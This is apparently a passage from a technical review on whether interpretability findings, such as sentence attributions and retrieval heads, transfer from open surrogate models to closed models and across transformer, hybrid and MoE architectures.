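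Random variation between runs explains almost none of the shortfall in attributions. Based on five repeats of every model, the highest achievable score is at least 0.913 for every pair. Part of the score comes from the structure of the prompt, since deleting the question weakens the answer in any model. When the researchers shuffled attributions among segments with the same role, position and answers, the median score across all pairs was still 0.175. Counting only sentences from the passage nearly eliminates the effect of prompt structure, and the score between open and closed models is then 0.365.

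Agreement was lower for finer or different interventions. The open-to-closed score fell to 0.130 when single words were deleted instead of sentences. In a separate test, the researchers rewrote the instructions in 400 prompts. Predictions from GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 agreed closely (0.84), but the rewrites shifted the two models' answers in largely unrelated ways (0.095).

### Why shared attention predicts so little

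Attributions can be positive or negative, but attention weights are never negative, so attention can't show which answer a sentence supports. It is somewhat better at showing how much the sentence matters. With the signs removed, one model's average attention explained 20% of the variation in another's attributions. For passage sentences alone, it explained 14%, while the size of the change in the surrogate's activation explained 42.5%. So some internal measurements on an open model are informative about another model, but attention is a poor choice.

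The researchers also averaged attention over every head and layer, so a handful of retrieval heads would hardly affect the result. Their finding supports the warning from Sharkey and colleagues that attention patterns can often mislead, but it isn't evidence against circuits tested by patching particular heads.

### Agreement on the answer

Much of the gap between predictions and attributions comes from pooling true and false statements, so the gap is weaker evidence than it seems that models agree on answers for different reasons. Suppose one model gives three true statements log-odds of 4, 5 and 6, and another gives them 5, 6 and 5. For three false statements, each model gives its own numbers again with a minus sign. The correlation within each group is zero, but $r^2$ over all six statements is 0.97 because both models can tell true from false.

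Chlenski and colleagues repeated the comparison within each group. These are the medians for open and closed pairs:

| Prompts | Predictions | Attributions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.669 | 0.404 |
| Correct answer is "true" | 0.429 | 0.388 |
| Correct answer is "false" | 0.333 | 0.320 |
| "True", and both models are right | 0.188 | 0.533 |
| "False", and both models are right | 0.150 | 0.489 |

Most of the gap disappears once the correct answer is fixed, and it reverses when both models are right. The reversal looks larger than it is in the last two rows, because selecting correct answers narrows the range of log-odds, which tends to lower correlations. Pooled prediction scores are still useful for choosing a surrogate, since model pairs with high prediction scores also tended to have high attribution scores (rank correlation 0.94).

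A surrogate's own attributions also indicate when to trust it. The researchers ranked prompts by how strongly the surrogate's answer depended on a single passage sentence. They then checked how often the surrogate and the target had the same most influential sentence:

| Target | Feed-forward layers | Qwen2.5-14B, top third / rest | Llama-3.1-8B, top third / rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | Dense | 86% / 53% | 82% / 48% |
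| Llama-3.3-70B | Dense | 86% / 52% | 84% / 47% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | MoE | 81% / 50% | 81% / 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | MoE | 83% / 46% | 81% / 43% |
| GPT-4o | Undisclosed | 82% / 47% | 79% / 42% |
| GPT-4.1 | Undisclosed | 76% / 43% | 70% / 42% |

Guessing would match on about 29% of the top third, and choosing the sentence that shares the most words with the question would match on 55% to 64%. The surrogates were much less useful for explaining mistakes. When a target was wrong and Qwen was right, the two models had the same top sentence in only 40% to 49% of cases, even in the top third.

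Llama 4 Maverick, the MoE model in the Llama set, is harder to match than the two dense Llamas by one to five percentage points in the top third. That gap is too small to attribute to its experts, since Maverick also differs from the dense models in size and training data. Gemini, whose developer describes the 2.5 generation as MoE, does about as well as Maverick. Expert routing evidently doesn't prevent two models from relying on the same sentence, but a deletion test can't show whether they use that sentence in the same way.

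### Models the method can't reach

The Claude and GPT-5 families return no log-probabilities, so the study couldn't include them. An outsider could instead estimate the log-odds by asking the same question many times and counting the answers. That works only when both answers appear often enough to count. At log-odds of 10, the less likely answer appears about once in 22,000 replies, and GPT-4.1's log-odds on BoolQ sometimes exceeded 30.

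Log-probabilities can be incomplete even when a service provides them. The services returned only the top 19 tokens, and for 15% of GPT-4.1's segments one of the two labels was missing. The main analysis excludes these segments, so it underrepresents cases where GPT-4.1 is nearly certain. Closed models can also change without notice. Gemini gave identical results in five repeats, but these correlated at only 0.925 with its results from two months earlier.

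The study has two larger limits as evidence on whether mechanisms transfer. It tests which sentences affect a choice between fixed answers, not the circuits behind that choice. It also can't isolate the effect of architecture, because the model families also differ in data, size, tokenizer and training. All five surrogates are dense transformers, so the study doesn't show whether a hybrid or MoE surrogate would match a closed model better.

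### Matched models trained from scratch

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review, says it is still an open question which findings depend on architecture. The most direct way to answer it is to train two models that differ only in architecture. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this at a useful scale. It replaces the sliding-window layers in Olmo 3 7B, three quarters of all its layers, with Gated DeltaNet, and keeps the tokenizer, data mixture and most of the training recipe the same.

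Some differences remained. The recurrent layers need more parameters, so the team reduced the number of heads from 32 to 30 and made their keys and queries smaller, but the hybrid still ended up with 7.0 billion parameters instead of 6.8 billion. The team also doubled the batch size in a later stage of training, and the released hybrid no longer uses rotary position embeddings.

The last change, though small, accounts for more than half of the hybrid's advantage at 64,000 tokens on RULER, a test of long-context skills. The released hybrid scored 85.0 and Olmo 3 scored 70.9, a difference of 14.1 points. A version of the hybrid that kept Olmo 3's method of extending the context scored 76.9, only 6.0 points above Olmo 3.

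Li and Merrill (2026), in *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, used the released pair to see which predictions the architecture affects. At each position $i$ they subtracted the hybrid's loss from the transformer's:

$$\Delta_i = \log p_{\text{hybrid}}(x_i \mid x_{<i}) - \log p_{\text{transformer}}(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

The hybrid gave the correct token about 3.9% more probability than the transformer did on content words such as nouns and verbs, and 2.4% more on function words such as "of". Its advantage almost vanished when the next token completed a phrase that had already occurred. In artificial tests, the hybrid did better at remembering which person or object had which property, and the transformer did better at closing brackets.

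These results fit the idea that attention handles copying while recurrent layers keep track of a situation, but they are only differences in output. Both models have full attention in a quarter of their layers, so researchers could test the mechanisms by looking for retrieval heads in each model and comparing the number of heads and the effect of disabling them. They would still need several seeds to rule out chance.

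### Converting one trained model

Converting a trained transformer to another architecture takes far less compute than training a new model from scratch. In *Distilling to Hybrid Attention Models via KL-Guided Layer Selection*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) copied the attention weights of trained transformers with about three billion parameters into linear-attention layers. They trained the new layers on 100 million tokens to reproduce the original hidden states, then trained the whole model on 600 million tokens to reproduce the original output probabilities.

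Because the starting model was the same each time, they could vary the number of softmax layers from one to all but one. Scores on RULER rose steadily with each softmax layer kept, while scores on short commonsense questions barely changed and were close to the original model's with just one softmax layer. In a related test, a converted model whose attention reached back only 16 tokens also did well on the commonsense questions. This is good causal evidence that long-range retrieval in these models needs softmax attention and that answering short questions mostly doesn't.

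The conversion experiment is weaker evidence about models that started out as hybrids. The converted model inherits feed-forward layers that developed alongside softmax attention, so the experiment shows what recurrent layers can learn to imitate. Li and colleagues note that spacing the softmax layers evenly works well in models trained from scratch but poorly in converted ones. The extra training is another confound, which researchers could control for by training an unconverted copy on the same 700 million tokens.

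Lan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models*, offer a way to limit that confound. They first train a linear-attention substitute for every layer, then freeze all the weights and mix the two versions with one adjustable number per layer:

$$H_{\text{mix}} = \alpha\,H_{\text{full}} + (1 - \alpha)\,H_{\text{linear}}$$

Training adjusts only the $\alpha$ values, using prompts that hide a password in a long text. The objective penalizes both changes to the original hidden states and large values of $\alpha$. The model's weights can't adapt at this stage to compensate for a lost layer, so a high $\alpha$ suggests that the layer's softmax attention is hard to replace.

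Adjusting all the layers together also avoids the common mistake of testing each layer separately. If two layers can each do the same lookup, converting either one alone does no harm, so both seem unimportant, but converting both breaks retrieval. A low $\alpha$ therefore doesn't show that a layer played no part in the original model.

The nearest equivalent for mixture-of-experts (MoE) models is the close match between the retrieval heads of Mixtral and Mistral-7B. This match suggests that adding experts to a dense model can leave its attention circuits in place, but it doesn't suggest that an MoE model trained from scratch would develop the same circuits.

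### Tests by developers

Developers can patch their proprietary model directly instead of inferring its mechanisms from an open one. This can show whether the mechanism is present in that version of the model, at its full size and with its actual training. It doesn't show whether architecture is the reason, since the two models may also differ in size, training and other ways. To isolate the effect of architecture, the developer would also need models that are matched in everything else. Large developers probably have some already, because they ordinarily compare small versions of competing designs before a big training run.

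Outsiders can't repeat a developer's tests on a closed model, and the developer may publish only the favorable results. Google's probe results on Gemini are useful partly because they include the probe designs that failed. A developer would reduce this problem by agreeing with an auditor in advance on what would count as failure.

### A worked inference

Take the claim that a closed model retrieves information from its prompt with a few attention heads. To get there from the open models, a researcher has to assume five things:

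| Assumption | Support from open models | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The target has softmax attention | Leading open hybrids all keep some, and pure recurrent models retrieve poorly | The target uses an unpublished kind of memory, or the service searches the text with a separate tool |
| Attention heads choose what to retrieve | Their queries and keys do this in dense transformers | An indexer or a recurrent layer makes the choice |
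| A few heads do most of the work | In models from four families, 3% to 6% of heads were retrieval heads | Much larger models spread the work over more heads |
| The same heads work at the lengths people use | Tests on prompts of up to 50,000 tokens | Different parts take over on longer prompts |
| The same heads handle the task in question | Tests in which the prompt states the answer | The answer has to be inferred, or is in an image |

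If the five assumptions were independent and each had a 90% chance of being true, there would be a 59% chance that all five were true. The real chances are unknown and the assumptions are not independent, but a claim that depends on five uncertain assumptions needs strong evidence for each.

The second assumption already fails in Qwen3.5-9B, where a recurrent block determines which entry the softmax heads read. *Who Asks, Who Answers* reports that removing this block left accuracy between 76% and 100%, depending on the prompt format. Someone who saw only the answers could easily miss that the block matters.

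A closed model's log-probabilities don't help much to show how it retrieves an answer. Deleting the sentence that contains the answer should sharply reduce the answer's log-odds whether the model retrieves it through three attention heads, three hundred or a recurrent state, so observing that drop doesn't favor any of these explanations.

A better output test would be to ask for one item from longer and longer lists of random pairs. A fixed-size memory must eventually fail, while attention can keep a separate record of every pair. If a closed model still answers almost perfectly on very long lists, it probably has some memory that grows with the prompt, provided the service isn't using a search tool. That would support the first assumption, but it wouldn't show how many heads are involved. A drop in accuracy would be hard to interpret, because attention also gets less precise on long prompts.

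Testing the remaining assumptions requires access to the weights. A developer could compute retrieval scores for every head, disable the top 5%, and compare the damage with the effect of disabling an equal number of random heads, using both short and long prompts. To test whether those heads also choose the item, the developer would run two prompts with the same list but different questions, then copy the input to the heads' queries from one run into the other. If the answer changes to match the copied question, the choice was made before those heads, and the developer would have to trace it back through the earlier layers.
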